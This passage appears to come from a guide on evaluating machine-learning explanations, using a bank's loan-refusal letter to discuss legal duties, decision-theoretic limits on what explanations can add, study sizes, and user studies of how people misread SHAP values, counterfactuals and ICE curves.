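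Some counterfactuals still don't give a person enough information to contest a decision. The one about our applicant's debts shows the €14,000 figure, so she can notice if it is wrong. But suppose she earns €48,000 and the bank has recorded €31,000. The correct income would have got her the loan, but a letter about debts gives her no reason to suspect a mistake. The CJEU treats checking the accuracy of one's data as part of the separate right to access that data. An evaluator should therefore test the letter together with a copy of the record.

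The AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system has to answer, as the online guide *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. Article 13 requires the developer to supply instructions that help that organisation understand the system. The Act calls the developer the "provider", although in the loan example the bank provides the explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) suggest in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that cards stating what a reader may conclude could help to meet such duties.

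The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the Act in July. For the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, it moved three sections of Chapter III, including the one that contains Article 13, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among these uses. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections and the amendment left it unchanged, so it began to apply on the original date.

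Two other provisions make the present effect of Article 86 hard to predict. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among the postponed sections. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exemption also covers Article 86, so a bank's existing model could stay outside that article for years. If a system automatically refuses an applicant, the applicant has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

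In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to state their reasons for adverse decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which it withdrew in May 2025, but the duty remained in place. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, the CFPB issued a new circular on 5 May 2026 that again holds lenders responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons when they use such algorithms.

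Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender's policy could be unlawful because of its unequal effect on a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. A notice can still help an applicant correct her file, but evidence of unequal effects now carries less weight under this regulation.

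### When two purposes conflict

Whether the form favours the bank or the applicant depends on how it defines success. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people and 50 of them have a mistake in their record. It could send either of two letters:

| | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| People who contest the refusal | 20 | 120 |
| Mistakes they find | 5 of 50 (10%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |

Which letter is better depends on the purpose of the explanation. Letter A leads to far fewer complaints, while letter B leads to seven times as many corrected mistakes, with 30 more corrections from 100 more reviews. The form should state the main purpose and set a limit for the other, such as a maximum number of reviews. Testing can't determine which purpose should come first, but where the GDPR applies, the CJEU has ruled that the main purpose is to help people contest decisions.

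Lenders also have reasons to withhold information. Martens and colleagues note that a counterfactual explanation stating what income would have been enough reveals the bank's threshold. But the CJEU does not accept secrecy as a general ground for refusing to explain. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests in the individual case. An evaluator can adopt the same arrangement and record who will see the information withheld from the applicant.

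Simplicity and completeness also conflict. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it gave the woman on each factor, and a list of scores covering twelve months. An expert, but few customers, could use these to check whether the company was telling the truth. The easiest solution is to write two specifications, one for a short letter and one for a full file that a regulator or court can examine. Both documents must describe the same model.

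A short letter has to leave out some reasons, and the bank chooses which. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender that tells a woman to raise her income, stay longer in her job and borrow less, but hides that the system would have approved a man. The specification should therefore set the rule for selecting reasons before anyone sees the ones the model produces.

### Who should write the specification

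If engineers fill in the form alone, they may describe their own needs. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, a 2020 report by Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, states that developers were using explanation methods to debug models, while people outside the organisation rarely benefited. Participants in the workshop behind the report wanted affected groups to take part in development. Yet the 33 participants were 15 machine learning developers, 3 designers, 6 legal experts and 9 policymakers, and nobody attended as someone subject to a model's decisions.

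The survey by Liao and colleagues suggests that such a group can miss what users value. When the purpose was to adjust a system's behaviour, experts rated personalisation 2.94 and potential users rated it 4.09. The researchers warn that the two groups may have understood the term differently. Even so, experts writing a specification alone would probably have ranked personalisation near the bottom.

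For the loan letter, the bank should include people it has refused, not only those who complained. It can ask them what they tried to do after the refusal and which facts about themselves they could check. It should also include loan officers and complaints staff, who know where the process goes wrong, and a consumer adviser or lawyer, because Suresh and colleagues note that people other than the decision subject may want to contest a decision. The bank should pay the applicants for their time and let them comment on the completed form, especially the success field.

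People with the time to take part may be better at dealing with banks than those who stay away. Participants in Bhatt and colleagues' workshop discussed a tool that explains refusals to people applying for rented flats. They expected brokers and well-informed applicants to use the explanations to improve their next application, while disadvantaged applicants would go on being rejected. An average can hide such a gap between groups. If 95% of experienced borrowers and 65% of inexperienced ones find the planted mistake, and the groups are equally large, the letter just reaches the 80% pass mark. The form should therefore set a minimum for each group.

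Applicants also cannot ask about an input they have never heard of, so someone with access to the model has to supply that knowledge.

The most serious limit is that the bank holds the power. It chooses whom to invite and can ignore what they say, then cite their presence as proof that the letter is fair. Improving the letter also does not settle whether the bank should use the model at all, which may be what the applicants most want to discuss. The specification should at least record which requests the bank rejected, who rejected them and why, so that an outsider can judge whether the applicants had any influence.

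## Calculating whether an explanation could improve a decision

Under the specification, an explanation passes if loan officers decide at least 3 more cases in 100 correctly with it than with the score alone. Before paying for a study, the evaluator can calculate whether any explanation could achieve this. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) offer a method in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to value an explanation by how much the information in it could improve a particular decision.

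### The best score anyone could reach

The evaluator first describes the decision in four parts:

- The **state** is the unknown fact that determines which decision is right. Here it is whether the applicant would repay.
- The **action** is what the person chooses, in this case to approve or refuse.
- The **utility**, u(a, s), is the score for taking action a when the state is s. The simplest version gives 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one.
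- The **signal** is what the person sees before choosing, such as the applicant's file, the model's score and perhaps an explanation.

The evaluator then works out how well a perfectly rational user would do. This imaginary user knows how often each signal occurs with each state and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. With a signal V, the user's average score is

R(V) = E[ max over a of E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

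The evaluator finds the best action for each signal the user might see and averages the resulting scores. A user with no signal has to treat every case alike, so R(∅) is the score of the best single action.

Suppose the bank has data on 1,000 applicants, whose files are of two kinds:

| File | Would repay | Would default | Best action | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (800 people) | 750 | 50 | Approve | 750 |
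| Weak (200 people) | 50 | 150 | Refuse | 150 |

Approving everyone gives the right decision 800 times, a score of 0.80. Making the best possible use of the file gives the right decision 900 times, a score of 0.90. Nobody can do better from the file alone, because nothing in it separates the 50 strong applicants who would default from the 750 who would repay.

Real files are harder because almost every one is unique. A user who had memorised the outcome for each file would seem to score 1.00 but would be no help with the next applicant. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases, learn the best action for each group from one part of the data, and test those actions on the rest. They accept a grouping only if the score falls by less than 0.01 on those remaining cases.

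### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three values. In the formulas, X is everything in the file, A is the decisions officers make without the explanation, and B₁ and B₀ are their actual average scores with and without it.

| Value | Formula | What it measures | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(∅) | The most anyone could gain from the information in the case | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
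| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(A) | The part of that gain that people's own decisions do not already contain | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 |
| Behavioural | B₁ − B₀ | The change in people's actual score when they get the explanation | Needs a study |

R(A) is the score of a rational user who sees only the officers' decisions. Suppose the officers approve 800 applicants, of whom 740 would repay, and refuse 200, of whom 140 would default. A user who follows these decisions is right 880 times out of 1,000, so R(A) is 0.88.

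R(A) measures information, not skill. Officers who reversed every decision would score 0.12, but a rational user would learn to do the opposite and still score 0.88. The evaluator should also record the officers' actual score, because officers who use their own information badly have more room to improve. In this example their actual score is also 0.88, so no explanation of the file can add more than 2 right decisions in 100, which is below the pass mark of 3.

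Switching from SHAP values to counterfactuals would not change this, because the upper limit depends on the task, not on the explanation method, as Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*. The bank would do better to look for new information about applicants. The limit could be higher than 0.90 if officers know things that aren't in the file, for instance from an interview. To check, the evaluator calculates the best score achievable from the file and the officers' decisions together, and uses that as the limit if it is higher.

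The result also depends on the utility. If the bank earns €1,000 on a repaid loan, loses €5,000 on a default and gets nothing from a refusal, it would earn €500,000 from the 1,000 applicants with perfect use of the file and €440,000 with the officers' decisions. The remaining gain is €60 per application, which may be worth pursuing even though it comes from only 2 decisions in 100. When the right utility is unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for a range of utilities and taking the worst case.

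A large complementary value does not mean that the explanation supplies it. Guo and colleagues separate what a user could learn from the explanation Z itself, R(A ∪ Z) − R(A), from what the user would still have to get from the case, R(X) − R(A ∪ Z). In an example with chest X-rays, the images could add about 0.12 to the doctors' decisions, but SHAP values and three other kinds of explanation added little by themselves. (The researchers inferred those decisions from radiology reports with a set of rules.)

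An earlier experiment by Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested whether complementary information predicts what helps people. The researchers asked 421 participants to estimate house prices, first alone and then with a model's help. They disguised two of the six facts about each house, so a model that used those facts had information the participants lacked. An explanation highlighting where the model had this extra information reduced the participants' percentage error by 6.94 points, compared with 5.88 for SHAP values alone and 5.96 for the prediction without an explanation. The advantage was about one point in a task designed to produce it, so the result supports the idea but doesn't show how much an ordinary workplace would gain.

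### Why a perfect reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that if an explanation is computed from the inputs X and the model's output Ŷ, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The proof is that anyone who has the inputs and the output, and can reason without limit, could work out the explanation themselves. Receiving it therefore doesn't change their beliefs about the state, so it doesn't change their decisions either.

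Any benefit must then come from making up for human limits. An officer with three minutes may overlook the short credit history, and an attribution can draw attention to it. Another officer may judge the risk correctly and still choose badly, and an explanation may help that officer decide whether to rely on the model this time. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that people may misinterpret a model's advice or give it too much or too little weight. But people need some knowledge to use an explanation. Someone with no idea how debts or the model's scores relate to repayment can't judge a list of contributions, and would need to be told directly how likely the model is to be right.

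The proposition does not cover every explanation. If a letter includes a fact from outside the file, even a perfect reasoner may learn from it. The same is true when the user doesn't know which model produced the output, because an explanation can then carry information about the model.

### How large a study would have to be

The possible gain determines how many decisions a study needs. To compare two proportions p₁ and p₂ with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each group needs about

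n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For 0.88 against 0.90, this gives 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 independent decisions per group. At three minutes per decision, the two groups would take roughly 380 hours in total. This assumes the explanation achieves the whole possible gain. Detecting half that gain, with officers going from 0.88 to 0.89, would require about 16,000 decisions per group.

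An evaluator who looked only at the theoretic value would plan for a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 and collect about 200 decisions per group. This study would have about a 10% chance of detecting the real rise of 0.02, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the explanation was useless.

Decisions by the same officer are also correlated, because some officers are stricter than others. If each officer makes 50 decisions and the correlation between them is 0.05, the required number of decisions rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, to about 13,000 per group. Having every officer work both with and without the explanation, in random order, usually reduces this number.

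Even a large study is hard to interpret if participants do not know what counts as a good decision. Suppose the bank tells officers to be accurate but judges them by profit. If an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, approval is more likely to be correct than rejection, but at the amounts above the loan would lose €800 on average. An officer who approved it would have followed the instructions but would look incompetent in the results. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that reported flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only 10 had at least one condition in which participants received enough information for a perfectly rational person to find the best answer.

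### Fake reviews and real opinions

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two published experiments. In the first, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from ones that paid writers had invented (*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*). People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time. In the second, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*). People and the model were about equally accurate on this task, and the comparison group already saw the model's confidence.

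These are the behavioural values, as changes in the proportion of right answers, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of the words with most weight in the model | +0.10 [0.07, 0.13] |
| | Two similar reviews | +0.08 [0.04, 0.11] |
| | Heatmap of random words | +0.07 [0.03, 0.10] |
| Opinions about books | Words supporting the model's answer | +0.01 [0.00, 0.02] |
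| | Words supporting each answer | 0.00 [−0.01, 0.01] |
| Opinions about beers | Words supporting the model's answer | −0.01 [−0.02, 0.00] |
| | Words supporting each answer | −0.02 [−0.03, −0.01] |

Two other kinds of explanation for the opinion tasks, including one written by experts, also changed accuracy by no more than 0.01.

The calculated values fit this pattern. In the hotel task, people's decisions without an explanation contained only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left much room for improvement. In the opinion tasks, the explanations added almost nothing to what people's decisions already contained. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted the disappointing result, but they already knew the result when they did the calculation, and the test covered only two experiments.

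The random heatmap is harder to fit in. It highlighted ten words chosen by chance, so it contained no information about whether a review was fake, yet it produced about two thirds of the real heatmap's gain. Lai and Tan's data suggest why. People who saw the random heatmap agreed with the model 73.4% of the time. If they had done so regardless of whether it was right, their accuracy would have been

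0.734 × 0.87 + 0.266 × 0.13 = 0.673

People who saw only the model's answer were right 61.9% of the time. More agreement with a good model therefore accounts for about 5 of the 7 points, and that agreement required no understanding. With a model that was wrong more often than right, the same increase in agreement would have made people's decisions worse.

The real heatmap may have done more than this, since people who saw it agreed with the model more often (78.7%). But its advantage in accuracy is only 0.03, and the two intervals overlap. Simply telling people that the model was 87% accurate raised their accuracy to 74.6%, slightly above the 72.5% they reached with the heatmap. All these groups did worse than the model alone, and meta-analyses of human-AI studies usually find the same when the model is better than the people.

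A behavioural gain is therefore weak evidence that people used the information in the explanation. To test whether they did, an evaluator needs at least two extra groups, one shown a meaningless explanation that looks the same and one shown a plain statement of the model's accuracy. For our loan officers, the meaningless explanation could be a SHAP list with shuffled contributions. Participants should make practice decisions rather than decide real loans.

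### An audit with a language model as the judge

Guo and colleagues also tried their method on auditing. They trained one language model on online comments that included toxic ones and another on comments that included none. The auditor saw a prompt and a model's continuation, and had to decide which of the two models had written the continuation. The explanation listed one to five features, each with a short description. Features are recurring patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's internal activity.

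The theoretic value increased with the number of features up to three, then levelled off. The judges' accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but improved by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. Guo and colleagues take the gap between the judges' score and the best possible score as a sign that the judges missed available information and might benefit from training.

However, a language model, Qwen3-14B, made every judgment instead of people, and it had also written the descriptions of the features. Only the prompt with features told the model to act as a security analyst. This wording probably made little difference, since a single feature brought no gain under the same prompt. The demonstration shows how to do the calculation for an audit, but it is not evidence that the features help human auditors.

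### Simulated users as a cheaper test

An older approach uses a stand-in for human participants. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a separate algorithm for each explanation method. The algorithm receives what a participant would see, learns from examples with the right answers, and then answers new questions. High accuracy means that the material contains the information someone needs for the task.

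They compared these results with those of human participants, 20 per condition. In one task, participants saw a piece of furniture and its price and had to say whether the price would rise if the furniture were longer. In the other, they had to detect whether the training data contained a particular fault, in which an average had replaced some people's ages. The explanations included LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one case, and GAM, a type of model that adds up a separate effect for each input.

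| Explanation | Furniture: algorithm | Furniture: people | Data fault: algorithm | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The algorithm picked out the explanations that helped people, which differed between tasks. It was much less useful for predicting small differences in performance. In the furniture task, it did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. Its accuracy is also a poor guide to how well people will do, as the gap between its 99.7% and people's 69.4% shows. Chen and colleagues recommend using the method to choose which explanations to test on people, and checking faithfulness separately because the algorithm can learn from a misleading explanation.

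The furniture task also shows where Proposition 1 stops applying. The prices came from many different models, so the measurements and the price did not determine the answer. An explanation could therefore add information about the model that produced the price.

A simulated user can show that SHAP values contain the information a loan officer needs, but not whether the officer already knows it. Guo and colleagues' method subtracts what people already know, but it requires a sample of their decisions. If the bank has a record of past decisions and outcomes, the evaluator should start with Guo and colleagues' method, and simulate users only if the results show that decisions could still improve.

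Language models could replace the trained algorithm, and they need no training for the task. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 of them on adaptations of five studies of explanations with human participants. It compared only how people and models ranked the explanations, so a language model that overrated every explanation by a similar amount could still rank them correctly. In a task about improving a medical model, 12 of the 14 language models tended to agree with the human ranking, but the agreement was clearly better than chance for only five. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reached a more negative conclusion about using simulated users to test AI agents, after comparing them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

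For the loan officers, the true difference between explanations is at most 0.02. A language model that overrated one explanation by 0.03 more than another could rank the two incorrectly, so it cannot replace the large study.

### Purposes the calculation cannot value

The method needs a true answer for each case, which a bank often lacks. The bank learns whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. Any estimate of the 0.90 therefore depends on assumptions about the refused applicants, and the evaluator should vary these assumptions to see how much the result changes.

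The calculation also needs a utility function, and some purposes of an explanation can't sensibly be expressed as one. The evaluator can score whether an applicant finds a planted mistake, because the record is either right or wrong. But the applicant's right to contest a decision, her dignity and the bank's accountability matter even when her file turns out to be correct. If the calculation shows that an explanation cannot help the loan officers, the bank has a reason not to build one for them, but it still owes refused applicants the reasons for its decision.

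## Testing how people read the explanation

The attribution in our applicant's letter lists +9 for her existing debts. She may conclude that paying off some of them would lower her risk score. With this bank's model she would be right, but the letter does not support that conclusion, because the +9 compares her with the average applicant and does not show how her score would change if her debts did. Her conclusion would be an **out-of-scope inference**, one that a reader draws from an explanation that does not support it. If the evaluator asks her only whether the letter is clear, she will probably say yes, and nobody will notice the inference.

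The third step is therefore to find out what recipients conclude from the explanation. Interviews show which conclusions they draw, and a quiz then shows how many of them draw each one. The next step covers whether those conclusions are true of the model.

### Interviews to collect conclusions

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, used a protocol that suits the loan letter well. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants studied one explanation at a time for two minutes and then answered four questions from that explanation alone:

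- Which three inputs had the biggest effect on the applicant's score?
- Did the current value of a certain input count for or against the applicant?
- If that input increased and everything else stayed the same, would the score rise or fall?
- What could the applicant change to get a score of 50?

After each answer, the interviewer asked how the participant had reached it. None of the explanations contained enough information to answer all four questions, so participants had regular opportunities to notice that something was missing.

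An evaluator can also watch people use an explanation. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's outputs, such as whether it would rate a wine as good or bad. Two of the researchers labelled the students' remarks and grouped the labels into strategies, which a third colleague reviewed. Some students who saw how important each input was looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the input values. One chose the same rating whenever "vinegar taint" mattered more than alcohol. This strategy is flawed because an input's importance depends on its value. Students who also saw whether each input counted for or against the prediction all added up the contributions, which is a more sensible strategy.

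A few interviews are enough to find common readings but not rare ones. If one reader in five draws a certain conclusion, the chance that at least one of nine interviewees draws it is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. If only one reader in twenty draws it, the chance is 37%.

Someone who knows the explanation method then has to judge whether the explanation supports each conclusion, contradicts it or leaves it open. Even researchers can mark a conclusion as supported when it isn't. The explanations in the credit card study included individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how one person's score changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. All nine participants added up changes from several curves to work out how to reach a score of 50, and Xuan and colleagues classed this question as one that the curves can answer. But adding the changes gives the right total only if the inputs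 do not interact. In the model x₁ × x₂ with both inputs at 0, each curve is flat, yet changing both inputs to 1 raises the output to 1.

### A quiz with two scores

The quiz turns the collected conclusions into statements. Some concern what the explanation shows and others go beyond it. For each one, the reader chooses "true", "false" or "I cannot tell from this explanation". These statements would suit our applicant's attribution:

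| Statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Your debts raised your risk score more than your income did. | True |
| Your time in your current job raised your risk score. | False |
| Paying off €2,000 of your debts would lower your risk score. | Cannot tell |
| Debts are the most important factor for most applicants. | Cannot tell |
| People with debts like yours usually fail to repay. | Cannot tell |

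The evaluator scores the two kinds of statement separately, because a combined score can hide the problem. Here are invented results for a quiz with equal numbers of each kind:

| Readers | Statements within scope | Statements out of scope | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Letter B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Someone who always chooses "cannot tell" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Letter A is easy to understand, but readers can easily infer too much from it, so it needs a clearer statement of its limits. Readers of letter B have trouble understanding what it shows, so it needs simpler wording. Random guessing among the three answers would give a score of about 33% on both kinds of question.

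*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same research group, used this design with 200 people in the United Kingdom. Participants saw four explanations of models that predict the risk of a disease, and judged one statement of each kind per explanation. The models were simple enough for the researchers to confirm that every explanation was accurate, so any misreading came from the reader or the format.

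| Explanation | Correct on statements within scope |
|---|---|
| Map of how the prediction changes with two inputs | 85% |
| Chart of each input's overall importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The complete model | 50% |

On the out-of-scope statements, people did best with counterfactuals but were still right only 39% of the time. Across all eight statements, people chose "cannot infer" 1.9 times on average, although it was the correct answer to four of them. People who understood what the explanations showed were not significantly better at noticing what was missing.

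The researchers conclude that easily understood explanations are the most likely to mislead. The comparison between counterfactuals and the two easy formats supports this, but the results for the complete model do not. People found the complete model hard to read, yet they were not significantly more likely to recognise its limits than those of the chart or the map.

Some of the errors may also have come from general knowledge. One out-of-scope statement was that a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. A reader who has heard that obesity causes diabetes could mark this as true without looking at the chart. An evaluator can check for this by giving the same quiz to a group that sees only the decision. If that group marks a statement as true just as often, the explanation is not the source of the belief.

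### What people add to an explanation

In the nine interviews about credit cards, participants generally read correctly what each explanation showed. When they needed something else, they rarely concluded that it was missing. They made an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from it:

| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (SHAP) | The contribution shows what would happen if the input changed | 4 of 9 |
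| Counterfactual | The inputs that have to change are the most important ones | 7 of 9 |
| ICE curve | The shape or size of the curve shows how important the input was | 9 of 9 |
| ICE curve | The same trend holds for other applicants | 9 of 9 |

These assumptions are hard to notice because they are reasonable guesses. The assumption about the shape of the curve is wrong even for our bank's weighted sum. If the applicant owed exactly the average €8,000, her debts would contribute nothing to the difference between her score and the average score, however steep the curve for debts is.

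Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". An explanation leaves out details of how it was produced, and readers can ignore those details until they have a question that depends on them. The same explanation can therefore be adequate for one question and misleading for another.

The researchers then showed participants all three explanations together on a dashboard. It contained the answer to every question, but it did not reliably correct their mistakes. People tended to keep to the explanation they found most intuitive and use the others to confirm it. One participant had ranked the inputs by their ICE curves, saw that the attribution seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves show importance. Another did not understand the attribution and ignored it.

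A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation also left many mistakes uncorrected. One participant still believed that the inputs in a counterfactual were the important ones even after reading the attribution. The chatbot had supplied the right information but had not explained why the counterfactual could not provide it. All nine participants had formed their views before they saw the dashboard or the chatbot, so the interviews show that extra explanations are poor at correcting a misreading, though such explanations might still help to prevent one.

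### Data scientists misread explanations too

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's income. Each used either SHAP or a GAM, which shows each input's separate effect as a curve. The study focused on six common problems with data and models, several of which the researchers had planted. For example, they replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, which made the predicted income jump at that age.

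On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, and only four of the 11 noticed the one with age. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38, could not explain it and decided that it "makes sense". Some reasoned that such popular tools must be right.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those who used GAM answered questions about the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, although the two tools explained different models. For about half the participants, the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared at the top. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable. Across all groups, about two thirds considered the model ready for use.

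Neither part of the study had a group without explanations, so it shows that people using these tools miss problems, but not that the tools made them worse at finding them. Chen and colleagues' later test with the replaced ages did include such a group, and crowd workers did better with SHAP or GAM than without. However, these workers were asked directly about the fault, whereas Kaur's participants had to suspect a problem without prompting, as they would at work. So even when an explanation contains evidence of a fault, an expert may rationalize it.

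Experts may also mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviews business research papers that use SHAP or LIME and counts a paper as misusing these methods if it treats their results as evidence about real outcomes.

### Which groups read differently

Expertise affects how people misread an explanation more than whether they misread it. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched three robots perform the same actions. One robot gave its reasons in words, one only described each action, and one showed the numbers that determined its choices, which indicated how highly it rated each action but not why. Both groups placed unjustified faith in the numbers, for different reasons, and the people with an AI background were more inclined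 to do so.

In the 2023 experiment on disease risk, people with more education did better on both kinds of statement. A technical background helped people understand what the explanations showed but had no clear effect on whether they recognised the explanations' limits. A bank that tests its letter on its own analysts could therefore get a good score on the first kind of statement and learn little about how its applicants would read the letter.

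Other differences between readers are harder to predict. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with a model's help. Men made larger errors than women, and no other characteristic the researchers recorded explained the gap. The study wasn't designed to compare men and women, so the result needs replication. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) expected people who enjoy demanding mental work to make more accurate loan decisions with explanations, but found no significant difference among 288 participants.

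Culture has received much less attention. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed more than 200 user studies and found that most had sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general. They also point to psychological research in which people from Western and non-Western countries explained behaviour differently. The two groups might also misread a loan letter differently, but few studies could have detected this.

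For the loan letter, the evaluator should recruit people who have applied to this bank, include those who read the letter in translation, and decide before the test which groups to report separately. Small groups give imprecise results. If 30% of readers draw a false conclusion, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points in a group of 100 and about 18 in a group of 25.

### Why satisfaction and self-rated understanding mislead

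People's reports of whether they understood an explanation often disagree with their test results, although asking them is easier than testing them. In the 2023 experiment, people rated the importance chart and the map as the easiest to understand, but drew unsupported conclusions from both. Those who did so with the chart were also more confident in their answers than those who recognised its limits.

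People may even give lower ratings to an explanation that states its limits. In a later experiment, described below, Xuan and colleagues had a chatbot tell some participants what an attribution could not show. These participants recognised its limits more often, but rated it as less detailed than participants who were not told this. The two groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found it to understand. A bank that chose between letters by their satisfaction ratings might therefore reject the one that people misread least.

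How people rate an explanation can differ from how well they use it. In Cau and Spano's loan study, people rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than other explanations but made more accurate decisions with them. Röber and colleagues note that participants in earlier studies consistently said counterfactuals were helpful, while objective tests gave mixed results.

Good decisions don't prove understanding either. In Röber and colleagues' own experiment, people who received counterfactuals with ranges of values instead of single values estimated house prices more accurately than people without explanations, but were no better at predicting the model's output for a new house. To find out what people understood, evaluators therefore have to ask them about the explanation itself. Ratings still help evaluators find out whether a letter is so unpleasant that people stop reading it.

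### Remedies

**Training.** Kaur and colleagues gave every participant a tutorial on the tool and its charts, but few could then describe correctly what the charts showed. A standard tutorial is therefore not enough, even for people who build models for a living. The study cannot show whether the tutorial helped at all, because every participant received it. A bank could train its loan officers more thoroughly and test them afterwards, but it could not do the same for every applicant it turns down.

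To test the effect of telling people what an explanation cannot show, Xuan and colleagues gave 316 people either attributions or ICE curves for two applicants. One group received the explanation with a short note on what it showed. A second group could also question a chatbot, which pointed out when the explanation could not answer a question and why. The third group's chatbot did this too, and then supplied an explanation that could answer the question. Everyone then took a quiz about two new applicants without the chatbot.

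| Group | Attribution: within scope | Attribution: out of scope | ICE curve: out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a note | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplies the missing answer | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits helped considerably, and supplying the missing answer as well helped more. With the chatbot, people's scores on the statements within scope also rose. Those scores should have fallen if people had only learned to choose "cannot tell" more often.

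The experiment probably overstates what a bank could achieve. The chatbot's instructions listed the misreadings found in the interviews, and the quiz tested the same ones. Participants also had to ask at least five questions about each applicant, which few people would do with a refusal letter, and they took the quiz immediately afterwards. The chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the first group, so some of the improvement may come from the extra practice. No group received the additional explanation without the statement of limits, so the claim that people need both rests partly on the nine interviews. The results also may not apply to printed warnings, which can't reply to a reader's own question.

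The results in the table support only a particular kind of conversation, since the simpler chatbot in the interviews did not correct people's misreadings. A chatbot can also introduce mistakes. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports that ChatGPT sometimes confused the average output with the output for the person concerned, which in our applicant's letter would mean mixing up 20 and 38. The developers responded by adding definitions of the symbols to the instructions. Xuan and colleagues went further and had ordinary programs produce every number and chart, so that the language model only had to choose between them and describe them.

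**Seamful displays.** A seamful design deliberately shows where a technology is incomplete or uncertain. Hancox-Li and Kumar propose displays that block the most obvious reading when it is misleading, make the explanation seem less authoritative and allow several interpretations. For example, a chart could mark the contributions of strongly correlated inputs as uncertain, or use an unfamiliar shape instead of bars.

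They also mention log-odds, the scale on which SHAP often presents contributions to a probability. A reader may assume that +1 always raises the probability by the same amount, but it raises a probability of 50% to 73% and a probability of 90% to only 96%. A seamful chart would make it difficult to misread +1 in this way.

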